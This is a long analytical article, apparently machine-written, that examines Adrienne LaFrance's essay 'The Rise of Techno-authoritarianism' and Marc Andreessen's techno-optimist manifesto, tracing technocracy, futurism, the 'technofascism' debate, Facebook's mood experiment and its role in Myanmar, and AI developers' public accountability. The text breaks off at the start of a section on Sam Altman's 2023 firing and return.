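# Adrienne LaFrance's "The Rise of Techno-authoritarianism": Its Argument About Silicon Valley and AI, and the Replies

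## The essay and the manifesto it attacks

The American journalist Adrienne LaFrance published "The Rise of Techno-authoritarianism", an essay on the politics of Silicon Valley, in early 2024 in The Atlantic, the US magazine where she is executive editor. LaFrance argues that the people who run the largest technology companies share an antidemocratic ideology, the belief that those who build technology should shape society without constraint. She adds that they are now building artificial intelligence (AI) without the public's consent. Her main example of this ideology is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on his firm's website on 16 October 2023.

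The essay appeared in the March 2024 print issue as LaFrance's *The Despots of Silicon Valley* (2024) and online under its better-known title, "The Rise of Techno-authoritarianism." The online version was up by 30 January 2024, when RealClearInvestigations, a site that collects journalism, reproduced two of its paragraphs in the entry *The Rise of Techno-Authoritarianism* (2024). The magazine's podcast, Radio Atlantic, discussed the essay in its 8 February episode. The printed text does not use the word "techno-authoritarianism"; LaFrance calls the same thing "authoritarian technocracy."

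### LaFrance's earlier writing on technology

LaFrance joined The Atlantic in 2014 and oversaw its Technology Channel that year, according to her author page at the time (The Atlantic, *Adrienne LaFrance*). As a staff writer there, she covered technology, politics and the media (Nieman Reports, *Adrienne LaFrance*). She became executive editor in 2019. She still held the post in September 2026, when she and the editor in chief announced the hiring of the technology columnist Kevin Roose (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic*).

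Before 2023, LaFrance's criticism was aimed mostly at Facebook. In December 2020 she published "Facebook Is a Doomsday Machine", which Longreads (2021) summarized as the history of a company that built community on an unprecedented scale and stripped out everything good about it. The following October she wrote about internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had taken from Facebook. Hendrix (2021) noted in *The Facebook Papers* that LaFrance took them as evidence that the company endangered American democracy and that its employees knew it.

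LaFrance (2021) made the case most fully that autumn in *The Largest Autocracy on Earth*, which proposed that Americans treat Facebook as a hostile foreign power. She wrote that a nation needs land, a currency, a philosophy of governance and people, and that Facebook had everything on the list except much land. It was developing its own money, its founder Mark Zuckerberg liked to talk about principles of government, and 2.9 billion people used the service each month. Much of the 2024 essay is already there, including Zuckerberg's early slogan "company over country" and the complaint that Facebook needs its users to take its dominance as a given. She also placed the company within a worldwide autocratic movement. But she did not yet claim that the whole technology industry shared an ideology, and she singled out Facebook as the worst of the giants.

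LaFrance turned to AI in *In Defense of Humanity* (2023), published online as *The Coming Humanist Renaissance* (2023). She described how the philosopher Ralph Waldo Emerson found a new attachment to nature in an age of factories and steamships, and she called for a similar movement to meet the rise of "artificial superintelligence", AI that surpasses human ability. She proposed, among other things, a ground rule that people should disclose whenever an AI has had a part in a communication. She also wrote of the "tremendous power in defining ideals", a phrase she repeated almost unchanged among her remedies in 2024.

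### The course of the argument

LaFrance begins with Zuckerberg at Harvard some twenty years ago. In a leaked chat, he tells a friend that he has more than 4,000 emails, pictures and addresses of fellow students, and he insults the students for trusting him with them. At a Christmas party in 2007, he tells Sheryl Sandberg, later his chief operating officer, that he wants every American with an internet connection to have a Facebook account. LaFrance uses these anecdotes and a list of Facebook's later scandals to describe a way of doing business that she considers the norm for the whole industry. She then turns to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), which she expects to multiply the damage that social media did because companies with the same habits are building it.

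Greed and hypocrisy are ordinary faults in powerful businesses, but LaFrance believes that in Silicon Valley they rest on a coherent ideology, which holds above all that the power of technologists should have no limits. Her example from AI is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, for the public good. She reads the firing and quick rehiring of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023 as the victory of scale and profit over that purpose. She then turns to the American technocrats of the years after the First World War, who wanted a technological elite to replace representative democracy, and to the Italian futurists around the poet F. T. Marinetti, some of whom became fascists.

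LaFrance turns to Andreessen about halfway through the essay. She calls his manifesto extremist but says it is not fascist. She accepts its starting point, that technology has on the whole greatly improved human life, and finds some of its principles harmless. But she rejects the conclusion she finds in it, that any attempt to restrain technology is despicable. Andreessen complains of experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable", and she applies the same description to him and his peers. As a sign that Silicon Valley is warming to illiberal politics, she cites Donald Trump's share of the vote there, which rose from 20 percent in 2016 to 23 percent in 2020. This is weak evidence about a small group of founders and investors, because it measures how a whole region voted.

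LaFrance next quotes President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 farewell address, in which he warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". The quotation gives her worry a respectable American precedent, but it fits the rest of her argument imperfectly. Eisenhower was worried about public policy, while LaFrance has just written that the main dangers of authoritarian technocracy are not yet political in the traditional sense and lie in the control a few people have over the rules and norms of digital life.

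### Her remedies

LaFrance begins her remedies by admitting that for a long time she was closer to Andreessen's position on regulating technology. She thought that the social web could still be a net good and that the values that best served the public would eventually win out. She also doubted, and still doubts, that government could regulate it without doing harm of its own, and she would prefer to leave the work to market competition. She particularly distrusts the European model, with its "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some information about themselves removed from search results. LaFrance, who is an editor, thinks such laws conflict with American press protections and endanger the public's right to know.

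Her change of mind seems to have been gradual. In *The Largest Autocracy on Earth* she still called the internet, smartphones and social media, taken together, a net good, provided society insisted on platforms in the public interest. But she already thought regulators were right to pursue Facebook. By 2024 she had concluded that regulation was necessary because Silicon Valley's leaders "simply will not act in the public's best interest".

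LaFrance wants the government to protect children from the hazards of social media and break up monopolies and oligopolies that damage society. But she thinks regulation alone cannot cure what she calls "cultural rot", so she also wants universities to lead again in developing world-changing technologies. She suggests that Harvard, Stanford and MIT, whose endowments total roughly $110 billion, could pay for a consortium. The longest part of her program is for ordinary people, who she says should work out shared norms for using invasive technology among friends and in schools and places of worship. She wants them to challenge existing habits such as the use of apps and YouTube in classrooms, smartphone use by adolescents, and the widespread disregard for privacy. She also wants them to insist that the leaders of institutions that represent them use technology for the good of society, and to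 be careful with their attention, which she compares to a daily vote.

Hardly any of this deals with AI directly. LaFrance proposes no licensing of AI companies, no safety tests, and no public body with a say over what OpenAI or Google may build, although her central complaint about AI is that the public has no say. The consortium comes closest, since it would move some development out of the companies. Her confidence in individual attention also fits poorly with what she wrote in 2021, when she asked whether users could bring Facebook down by leaving and answered "Probably not", because a company that lost a billion users would still have two billion.

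### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993, and then founded Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, from April 2026, describes it as the richest such firm in Silicon Valley, with $90 billion in assets. The firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted an October 2023 episode of its podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), in which the two men answer listeners' questions about the manifesto.

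Andreessen wrote the manifesto as a creed, with many sentences beginning "We believe". Its argument starts from economic growth, which he considers the source of everything good. He argues that growth can come from more people, more use of natural resources, or technology. Since populations in developed countries are shrinking and resource use runs into physical and political limits, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth.

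In Andreessen's account, markets decide where the technology goes. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of what people want and can supply is too scattered for a central planner to gather, and that prices convey it. Andreessen also thinks that markets prevent the monopolies LaFrance wants the state to break up, because sellers must change or leave when buyers stay away. He cites another economist, William Nordhaus, for the estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its economic value while the rest goes to society, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. As he presents it, the estimate covers how creators and everyone else divide the benefits. It does not count harm to people who neither made nor bought the product, which is a large part of what LaFrance means by social costs.

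Technology and markets together form what Andreessen, with a phrase from the philosopher Nick Land, calls the "techno-capital machine". It works as a loop:

- Specialization and invention make goods cheaper.
- Cheaper goods leave buyers with money to spend on other things.
- That spending creates demand, and entrepreneurs invent new products to meet it.

He thinks human wants are infinite, so he sees no point at which the loop must stop. He also accepts the futurist Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, the idea that technological advances build on each other and so arrive faster and faster. But he thinks people have to drive this process, and he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined".

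The manifesto uses "accelerationism" to mean deliberately speeding up technological development. Techno-optimism is the broader view that technology is the main source of human progress and can solve the problems it creates, and a person may hold it without caring much about speed. LaFrance herself ends her essay by agreeing that technology is a key to a better world. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its members want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible with little regulation. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* points out that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, linked in the manifesto to two of the movement's anonymous leaders, and shared their picture of a battle between accelerationists and "decels", or decelerationists.

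The machine runs on energy and intelligence. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000, using nuclear fission now and fusion later. He expects a "takeoff" in intelligence as more clever people join the effort, people and machines combine into new systems, and AI improves the abilities of both. He does not mention AGI by name, but he calls AI "a universal problem solver". In the passage that critics quote most often, he argues from this that AI could prevent many deaths, from car crashes and pandemics to friendly fire in war, so people will die if it is slowed down. He calls the deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". This argument holds only if faster development saves more people than it kills, and Andreessen gives no estimate of the deaths that AI might cause.

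Critics of technology complain that it takes choices away from people as machines decide for them. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Andreessen concedes that this is "undoubtedly true" but argues that the freedom that comes with material abundance more than makes up for the loss. LaFrance would dispute that the gain outweighs the loss, and she would certainly dispute that technologists may make that trade for everyone.

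Toward the end of the manifesto, Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, "not bad people". He believes a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology for six decades under a dozen names, including "existential risk" (the danger that something such as AI could destroy humanity), "tech ethics", sustainability, social responsibility, risk management and the precautionary principle. His other targets include authoritarianism, central planning, cartels and regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulators. These complicate LaFrance's portrait of him, though a person can sincerely dislike authoritarianism in governments and still reject any check on investors. She mentions none of them. She also shortens two of his entries, which makes them sound more sweeping than they are. She lists "tradition" as an enemy where he wrote "blind deference to tradition", and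 "institutions" where he meant those that were once vigorous and truth-seeking but have since decayed. Her longer quotations are accurate.

Andreessen closes the manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work he recommends in place of notes. Most are economists, scientists and writers, from Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace to Richard Feynman. The two e/acc accounts come first. The list also includes John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel, and Marinetti. Earlier in the manifesto, Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti's futurist manifesto, replacing "poetry" with "technology" and crediting the passage only to "a manifesto of a different time and place".

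## What LaFrance means by "authoritarian technocracy"

LaFrance explains authoritarian technocracy through a list of beliefs rather than a one-sentence definition. She names six that the "new technocrats" of Silicon Valley tend to hold, and puts one above the rest, that their own power should be unconstrained. Someone could hold the other five without harming anyone. In her account, they become authoritarian because a few companies build them into systems that everyone uses, without consulting the public or properly informing it. The term therefore covers both a belief about who should decide and the power to act on it.

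### The six beliefs, checked against the manifesto

LaFrance calls Andreessen's manifesto representative of the technocrats' worldview, so most of the beliefs she lists should appear in it, but only the first appears explicitly.

| Belief on LaFrance's list | Closest passages in the manifesto | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress of any kind is good | Andreessen calls advancing technology "one of the most virtuous things that we can do" and thinks more technology can solve any material problem | Stated |
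| You should always build something, simply because you can | He urges people to build, and fast, but his reasons are growth and lives saved | Inferred |
| The free flow of information matters more than its quality | He champions free speech and attacks "trust and safety", the industry's name for content moderation, but he also professes belief in the truth | Partly inferred |
| Privacy is archaic | Nothing | Absent |
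| We should welcome machines that surpass human intelligence | He wants to drive intelligence "to infinity" but insists that people will remain the masters of technology | Partly inferred |
| The builders' power should be unconstrained | He rejects the precautionary principle and "risk management" but accepts the discipline of the market | Inferred |

For the rest of the list, LaFrance takes the contempt for privacy from Zuckerberg's Harvard chat and the duty to build from remarks by Zuckerberg and Altman. She quotes no one on the value of information or on welcoming superior machines. The list is a composite portrait of an industry, and she does not show that any one person holds all of these views. People often describe ideologies this way, but it is an awkward basis for her claim that this one is "clear and coherent".

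The last belief matters most, and the manifesto is harder to interpret on this point than LaFrance suggests. Andreessen accepts the market as a constraint, and warns that without its discipline there is "no limit to how crazy things can get". But he rejects nearly every other check, including those that might protect people who are not customers. His real disagreement with LaFrance is over whether a company should answer to anyone besides its buyers.

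LaFrance also leaves out passages that count against her reading. Andreessen names authoritarianism, central planning and monopolies as enemies, and writes that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". He is praising them as powerful countries, though, and gives voters and legislatures no part in deciding which technologies get built. He calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and treats politics as one of the things that abundance will leave room for. LaFrance infers that he is antidemocratic from the lack of a role for voters and legislatures and from his hostility to regulation. Her inference is reasonable for AI, since he equates slowing it down with killing people, but it goes further than anything he wrote.

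Her paraphrases also go further than her quotations. She writes that Andreessen concludes that any attempt to restrain technology, under any circumstances, is despicable. He comes close to saying this about AI, and he calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral", but he doesn't say it about technology in general. Her shortened versions of his entries on tradition and institutions also make his views sound more extreme.

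A third cut affects her argument more. Andreessen's sentence about "unelected, and unaccountable" experts begins with "the ivory tower", and LaFrance starts quoting just after those words. Without them, the sentence could describe any arrogant elite, which makes it easier to use against him. Her retort still holds with those words restored, because nobody elected Andreessen either, and he can lose money on an investment without suffering what its users suffer. But if he condemns unaccountable power, he can hardly also believe, as a matter of principle, that power should be unconstrained. LaFrance can instead support the charge that he exempts himself and his peers because he thinks the market already holds them to account.

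### Libertarians, oligarchs and authoritarian states

Other readers saw an older ideology in the manifesto. The day after it appeared, Fortune (2023) described it as a defense of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. In the 1990s, the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had named Silicon Valley's mixture of free-market economics and faith in computers the "Californian Ideology". Vagle (2025), in *Taking the Politics of Technology Seriously*, adds that this ideology continued the ideals of the early technocrats, which gives some support to the ancestry LaFrance proposes.

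Libertarians see the state as the main threat to freedom, while LaFrance thinks a company can also threaten it if its services are hard to live without. A libertarian would reply that users accepted the terms when they signed up. LaFrance also complains that AI developers treat people's "intellectual output" as a training manual for machines that will imitate them. The libertarian reply works less well here than for Facebook, because many of those people never signed up with the developers.

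Oligarchy, the rule of a wealthy few, requires no beliefs. A billionaire who buys influence only to lower his taxes is an oligarch even if he has no opinion about AI. Some writers do connect oligarchy with ideas about technology. An essay in Philosophy News (2025) calls the "tech broligarchy" a new form of oligarchy because it draws its symbolic power from an image of technology as an unstoppable force.

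The essay's online title may also confuse readers, because scholars generally use "techno-authoritarianism" for governments that control their populations with surveillance and data analysis. LaFrance is writing about private companies, and she says a select few already have "authoritarian control, more or less" over the digital world's rules and norms. The qualifier "more or less" is important because these companies' power is very different from a government's. Facebook can close a person's account but cannot put anyone in prison.

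Some people around Silicon Valley say openly what LaFrance has to infer from Andreessen. According to the Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* (2026), the investor Peter Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. The article also describes the writer Curtis Yarvin, whose start-up Thiel's firm helped fund and who wants to turn the state into a corporation under a monarch resembling a chief executive. TNI's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* reports that George Gilder, one of the manifesto's "patron saints", claimed inventors and investors were better prepared to lead the country than politicians, bureaucrats or academics. LaFrance mentions none of the three, although any of them would support her argument better than most of the manifesto does. They would also complicate it, since Thiel thinks monopolies drive progress and Andreessen lists them among his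 enemies.

### The engineers of 1919

The word "technocracy" dates from 1919, as does the Technical Alliance, the group of scientists and engineers in New York City LaFrance has in mind. Its intellectual leader, the economist Thorstein Veblen, wanted a "soviet of technicians" to take industry away from the capitalists. But according to The Brooklyn Rail, the alliance had no strategy for gaining power. Its members wrote reports on waste in American industry, did research with a radical labor union, and disbanded in 1921.

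The mass movement came only with the Great Depression. Howard Scott, a charismatic member of the old alliance with few scientific credentials, became a celebrity in 1932 and founded Technocracy Incorporated the following year. Its plan for government had several parts:

- The state would own all industry, in a few large enterprises, each under a board of technical experts.
- Energy vouchers would replace money and prices.
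- Every citizen would receive an income based on production quotas.
- Politics and political parties would disappear.

Andreessen rejects most of this. His case for markets depends on prices and rules out central planning, and he writes that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". But he shares the technocrats' view that technology drives history. The technocrat Harold Loeb called technology "the revolutionary agent of our period", meaning that it, rather than classes or nations, would transform society. The Brooklyn Rail describes a similar continuity, but with the large difference that today's technocrats want to save and steer capitalism, while the old ones wanted to abolish it. LaFrance uses the term "technocracy" without mentioning this reversal.

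Her brief history of the movement also has two weak points. She says it floundered because people preferred Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. But the technocrats split in January 1933, and later that month Scott ruined his reputation with a rambling radio address to four hundred bankers, economists and artists at a New York hotel, all before Roosevelt took office in March. The New Deal may explain why the movement never recovered its influence, though it still had hundreds of thousands of members in the late 1930s. LaFrance also says the technocrats' ethos was "action for its own sake", which is hard to reconcile with the two years they spent measuring industrial waste.

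LaFrance leaves out the evidence that would have helped her argument most. In the technocracy movement's later years, its followers wore gray, drove matching gray cars and gave Roman salutes, and a 1937 article in one of its magazines claimed that "upon biologic fact, theories of democracy go to pieces". Elon Musk's grandfather belonged to the Canadian branch, which the government banned in 1940. People often mention this link, but it is poor evidence of Musk's own politics.

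### Marinetti and the road to fascism

The other intellectual ancestor LaFrance gives authoritarian technocracy is F. T. Marinetti, who published the *Manifesto of Futurism* in 1909 and, she writes, followed it with "his" *Fascist Manifesto* in 1919. The connection between futurism and fascism was real but less direct than her sentence suggests. Marinetti wrote the second manifesto with the labor organizer Alceste De Ambris, and it called for votes for women and an eight-hour day. He quit the fascist movement in 1920 because he found it too reactionary, but later returned and supported Mussolini's regime.

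LaFrance writes that the change "wasn't inevitable", but that it shows how, in a time of unrest, a cultural movement can become a political ideology if it rejects the past and nurses a grievance. One case is enough to prove that this can happen, but to show how often it does, she would have to count the many artistic and technological movements that scorned tradition and never entered politics. Her second example, the poet Ezra Pound, adds little. She connects him to the technocrats by remarking that his slogan "Make it new" could have been theirs.

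The comparison with Andreessen is strongest on grievance. He opens by telling readers that they "are being lied to" and later describes a demoralization campaign. He disavows resentment and attributes it to his opponents, but LaFrance is right that his own text contains a good deal of it.

Andreessen and Marinetti have little in common on tradition, and they are opposed on war. Marinetti boasted that Italy's only worthy tradition was never to have had one, whereas Andreessen admires "the great technologists and industrialists who came before us" and hopes to make them proud. The futurists glorified war in 1909, but Andreessen thinks the best moral defense of markets is that they turn people who would otherwise raise armies toward peaceful work. Even in the passage he adapts from Marinetti, the "violent assault" is on "the forces of the unknown".

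Andreessen took a style from Marinetti but little of his politics. This agrees with LaFrance's verdict that the manifesto is extremist but "not a fascist document". She says this only after discussing Marinetti, Pound, Mussolini and Hitler, though, and readers are likely to remember the association with fascism longer than the disclaimer.

### Technofascism

Several later writers dropped her caution and used the word "technofascism". The historian Janis Mimura coined the term for the Japanese government of the 1930s and 1940s, in which a group of young officials around Kishi Nobusuke tried to plan the whole economy for war. Mimura (2011), in *Japan's New Order and Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere*, describes how these technocrats wanted to replace the political parties with a single mass party and place business under the state. They measured the economy by quotas and stocks of materials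 and largely ignored prices and profits. A 1943 law made munitions companies answer to the government instead of their shareholders.

Andreessen would find this system abhorrent. LaFrance is worried about companies that escape the state, so she does not mean this system either. But Japanese practice was looser than the theory. Companies sabotaged the early controls by keeping their best managers for themselves and refusing to let inspectors into their factories. Kishi then offered selected firms subsidies, financing and the freedom to decide how to meet the state's targets, and the government set up an advisory council of technocrats and industrialists.

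Mimura was writing about the 1940s, but by February 2025 she was applying the term to the second Trump administration. She told Chayka (2025), in *The technicization of American society*, that experts "with a technological mind-set and background, often engineers", now had a special role in government. She saw a new union of industry and state power. Her comparison depends on the state taking an active part, which LaFrance had not described a year earlier.

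In *Technofascism*, the philosopher of technology Coeckelbergh (2026) uses the word more broadly. Drawing on the classic literature on fascism and totalitarianism, he argues that digital technologies, their governance, and the politics around them all mirror features of fascism. LaFrance's narrower concept concerns the beliefs and power of the people who own the technology. It is also easier to test, because one can investigate what a particular investor believes, whereas almost any large modern organization will resemble fascism in some respect.

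Writers have continued to argue over labels. In *The Technofascist Mind*, Diehl accepts that words such as "illiberal", which LaFrance uses, are accurate, but compares using them to calling a hurricane windy. The Nation's *The Last Days of Discourse* (2025) prefers "reactionary modernism", meaning advanced technology combined with hostility to liberal politics. Durand Folco's *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* starts from an alignment of interests between the technology oligarchy and Trump's movement. Each of these labels relies heavily on events after LaFrance's essay.

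### From ideology to office

LaFrance judged that the main dangers were "not at this point political", at least in the traditional sense, and the Silicon Valley vote shares she cited gave little reason to think otherwise. By her figures, 77 percent of voters there chose someone other than Trump in 2020. His share had risen three points since 2016, compared with less than one point nationally, but nobody could have predicted from that what a few very rich men would soon do.

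Musk spent $277 million to help Trump win the 2024 election, according to Reclaimed Systems' *We should call this what it actually is*. Andreessen also backed Trump. A wiki entry titled *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires turned Andreessen away from the Democrats. If that is right, his motive was at least partly financial, which supports the charge of oligarchy better than the charge of ideology.

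*Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism* records that the guests at Trump's inauguration in January 2025 included Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Tim Cook of Apple, and Sundar Pichai and Sergey Brin of Google. Trump made the investor David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI. Musk led an effort to cut federal agencies and their staff, which The New Yorker's *Elon Musk's A.I.-Driven Government Coup* (2025) called a "seizure of power within the U.S. government".

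So the danger became political in the traditional sense within about a year. LaFrance had qualified her statement with "at this point", and she had named Musk among those warming to illiberal ideas, so she was not exactly wrong. But she had told readers to look for the threat in the rules and norms of digital life, and much of it came through campaign money and appointments. These events also weaken the reading of her opponents as libertarians, since people who only wanted the state to leave them alone would have had little reason to help run it.

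They do not fit her definition neatly either. Musk owed his position to an elected president and left the government at the end of May 2025. That September, Trump gave a dinner for more than two dozen technology leaders. The Brooklyn Rail reports that they competed for his approval there, hoping for contracts and lighter oversight. Zuckerberg promised to invest $600 billion and was then overheard on a microphone telling Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." In these cases, the technology leaders seem more like businessmen seeking a ruler's favor than technologists with unlimited power.

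The technologists closest to the government also disagree about what they owe it. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley should work for the nation again, as it did during the Cold War. According to *Our Straussian Techocracy* in Liberties, they accuse other founders of serving consumers' whims and of treating the United States as "a dying empire" that must not stand in their way. LaFrance might agree with the second complaint, but Karp's remedy is a closer union of technology companies and the state.

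## The argument that AI developers escape public accountability

LaFrance never sets out her case about AI step by step, but the essay contains four premises:

- Social media companies reshaped society without its consent and did serious harm.
- AI companies are following the same course.
- Their leaders excuse this by calling the technology inevitable.
- They will not restrain themselves.

She concludes that someone outside the companies has to constrain them. Her argument relies on the idea of public accountability, a term she uses once and does not define. It usually means that the people affected by a decision, or their representatives, can demand reasons for it and change it or punish those who made it.

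### Facebook's mood experiment

LaFrance's list of Facebook scandals includes the "secret mood-manipulation experiment" of 2012. For one week that January, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the ranked list of friends' posts. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others fewer with negative words. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one such word from a standard list. Each time the feed loaded, a post of the targeted kind had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random. A Facebook data scientist and two researchers from Cornell University then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

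The effects were tiny. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Cutting negative posts had the opposite effect, of about the same size. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, and psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect. The researchers replied that on a network as large as Facebook, even 0.001 would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The study also measured only the words people wrote, and a person may write more gloomily after reading gloomy posts without feeling any worse.

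The researchers took users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. The journal's editor, Verma (2014), later wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research. But he called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. LaFrance is right that users did not know about the experiment, so it is good evidence that Facebook acted without meaningful consent, though it does little to show that Facebook hurt anyone.

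### Facebook in Myanmar

LaFrance makes a much graver charge about Myanmar, writing of Facebook's "participation in inciting genocide" there in 2017, when the military killed members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and burned their villages. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It also judged the company's response slow and ineffective. But the mission did not determine how far the posts had led to real violence, and it asked for an independent examination. Its chairman had gone further that March, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018).

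Facebook paid the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess Facebook's role in these events. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) drew on talks with about 60 people in Myanmar and Facebook employees. It found that posts "have been linked to offline violence" and that local organizations had been raising concerns with the company since 2012. By mid-2018, Facebook had around 20 million users in Myanmar and no staff there. BSR also warned against overestimating Facebook's link to the abuses, because focusing on the company could draw attention away from the government and the military.

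Warofka (2018) presented the findings for Facebook in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* and agreed that the company had not been "doing enough" to prevent incitement before 2018. Many news outlets took this as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objected that the assessment itself was "anodyne" and gave a different picture.

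UN investigators examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 and found thousands of hateful posts. IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) reports that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military, often using the same administrators and internet addresses. Facebook removed the pages only in August 2018. Facebook's own software also spread some of the hatred. In 2014 the company gave users stickers with messages such as "Think before you share" to post under hateful content. According to Amnesty International, the ranking algorithm treated the stickers as a sign that people were enjoying a post and showed the post to more people.

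"Participation in inciting" suggests that Facebook shared the generals' purpose, and none of these investigations found that. They support the charge that Facebook long neglected the problem despite years of warnings, and that its software sometimes amplified the incitement. This is enough to support LaFrance's premise.

The victims have not been able to hold the company to account in an American court. In April 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that a suit by two Rohingya women against Meta, Facebook's parent company, was barred by Section 230, the US law that protects web companies from liability for what their users post. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reports that two of the three judges said they sided with Meta only because the court's earlier decisions required it. The women then asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed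 the request, according to Curley's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (2026).

American states did better in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 of them that it had addicted teenagers to its platforms and hidden the harm. Meta must also make changes that include a "hard cap" on children's daily use and no push notifications during school hours (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement only slightly weakens LaFrance's claim that Silicon Valley's social engineering was "without consequence for its architects", because the sum is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue and the deal ended the trial before Zuckerberg had to testify. Thousands of other suits against social media companies are going ahead. Until now the pressure has come mainly from the courts, since the industry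 has avoided most federal regulation (Axios, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*, 2026).

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies resemble the social media companies in several ways. A few firms control the leading products, and one of them, Google, also owns YouTube. They release new systems to millions of people and learn about many of the harms afterward. They also trained those systems on other people's work, mostly without asking.

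The two technologies are also merging. Ryan Nelson, a judge in the Rohingya case, wrote that modern recommendation algorithms are "opaque, esoteric" and, when they use AI, sometimes "incomprehensible" even to their designers. If nobody can explain why a system did something, a court will struggle to decide who is responsible.

But in Myanmar the military wrote the posts and Facebook spread them, whereas a chatbot generates its own answers. Its maker can less easily blame users, and Section 230 probably gives the maker less protection.

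AI companies also earn their money differently from Facebook, which sells attention to advertisers. They have relied mainly on subscriptions and business customers, so they have less reason to keep people "addicted to our feeds", as LaFrance puts it. But OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so this difference is shrinking.

The largest difference between social media and AI is how many people have to use the product before it becomes dangerous. Social media did its damage through mass use over many years, while a very capable AI model could do great damage in the hands of a few people, or even before its developer released it. This makes LaFrance's conclusion more urgent. The states sued Meta in 2023 and settled in 2026, and a remedy that slow would be of little use against a sudden catastrophe.

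LaFrance also overstates how careless the companies were when she writes that they are "certainly not operating with any degree of transparency or caution". When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it published a long account of the model's risks and the tests it had run, though it refused to disclose the model's size or its training data. She could fairly have said that the companies showed too little transparency or caution.

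### The claim that AI is inevitable

LaFrance says that none of this would happen without a "philosophy of inevitability", which she defines as "the idea that if you can build something new, you must." Her evidence includes a remark Zuckerberg made to The New Yorker years earlier: "If we didn't do this someone else would have done it." But her definition describes a duty to build whatever is possible, while Zuckerberg was predicting what other people would have done. Someone can believe that prediction and still wish that nobody would build the thing.

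The two claims have opposite consequences for regulation. If people had a duty to build whatever they could, any law that stopped them would be wrong. But if a company builds a dangerous technology only because its rivals would do so anyway, a law that binds all of them removes that reason for building it. The prediction that rivals would build it anyway therefore gives LaFrance an argument for outside constraint, provided the law can bind every serious rival, including those abroad.

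The prediction is also a weaker excuse than it sounds, because whoever builds a technology still chooses how to build it. Even if somebody was bound to create a huge social network, another company might have responded faster to six years of warnings from Myanmar. In AI, the prediction can help make itself true, because each company can cite the others as its reason for hurrying.

LaFrance's other quotation comes from Altman, who told her colleague Ross Andersen in 2023 that "in a properly functioning world, I think this should be a project of governments", referring to the development of AGI. She adds that he was going to keep building it himself anyway. Altman is conceding that a public body would be the proper developer, not claiming a duty to build, and he presents his own company as second-best in a world that does not work properly. LaFrance could have made more of this concession from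 the head of a company she is criticizing, whether it was sincere or merely convenient. If governments ought to be doing this work, they have at least as good a claim to supervise whoever does it in their place.

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

LaFrance interprets Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023, within a week of the nonprofit's board firing him, as a victory for profit over both safety and "public accountability." She wrote soon afterward and relied on reports that his opponents thought he was putting speed ahead of safety. Witnesses have since given a more complicated account under oath.

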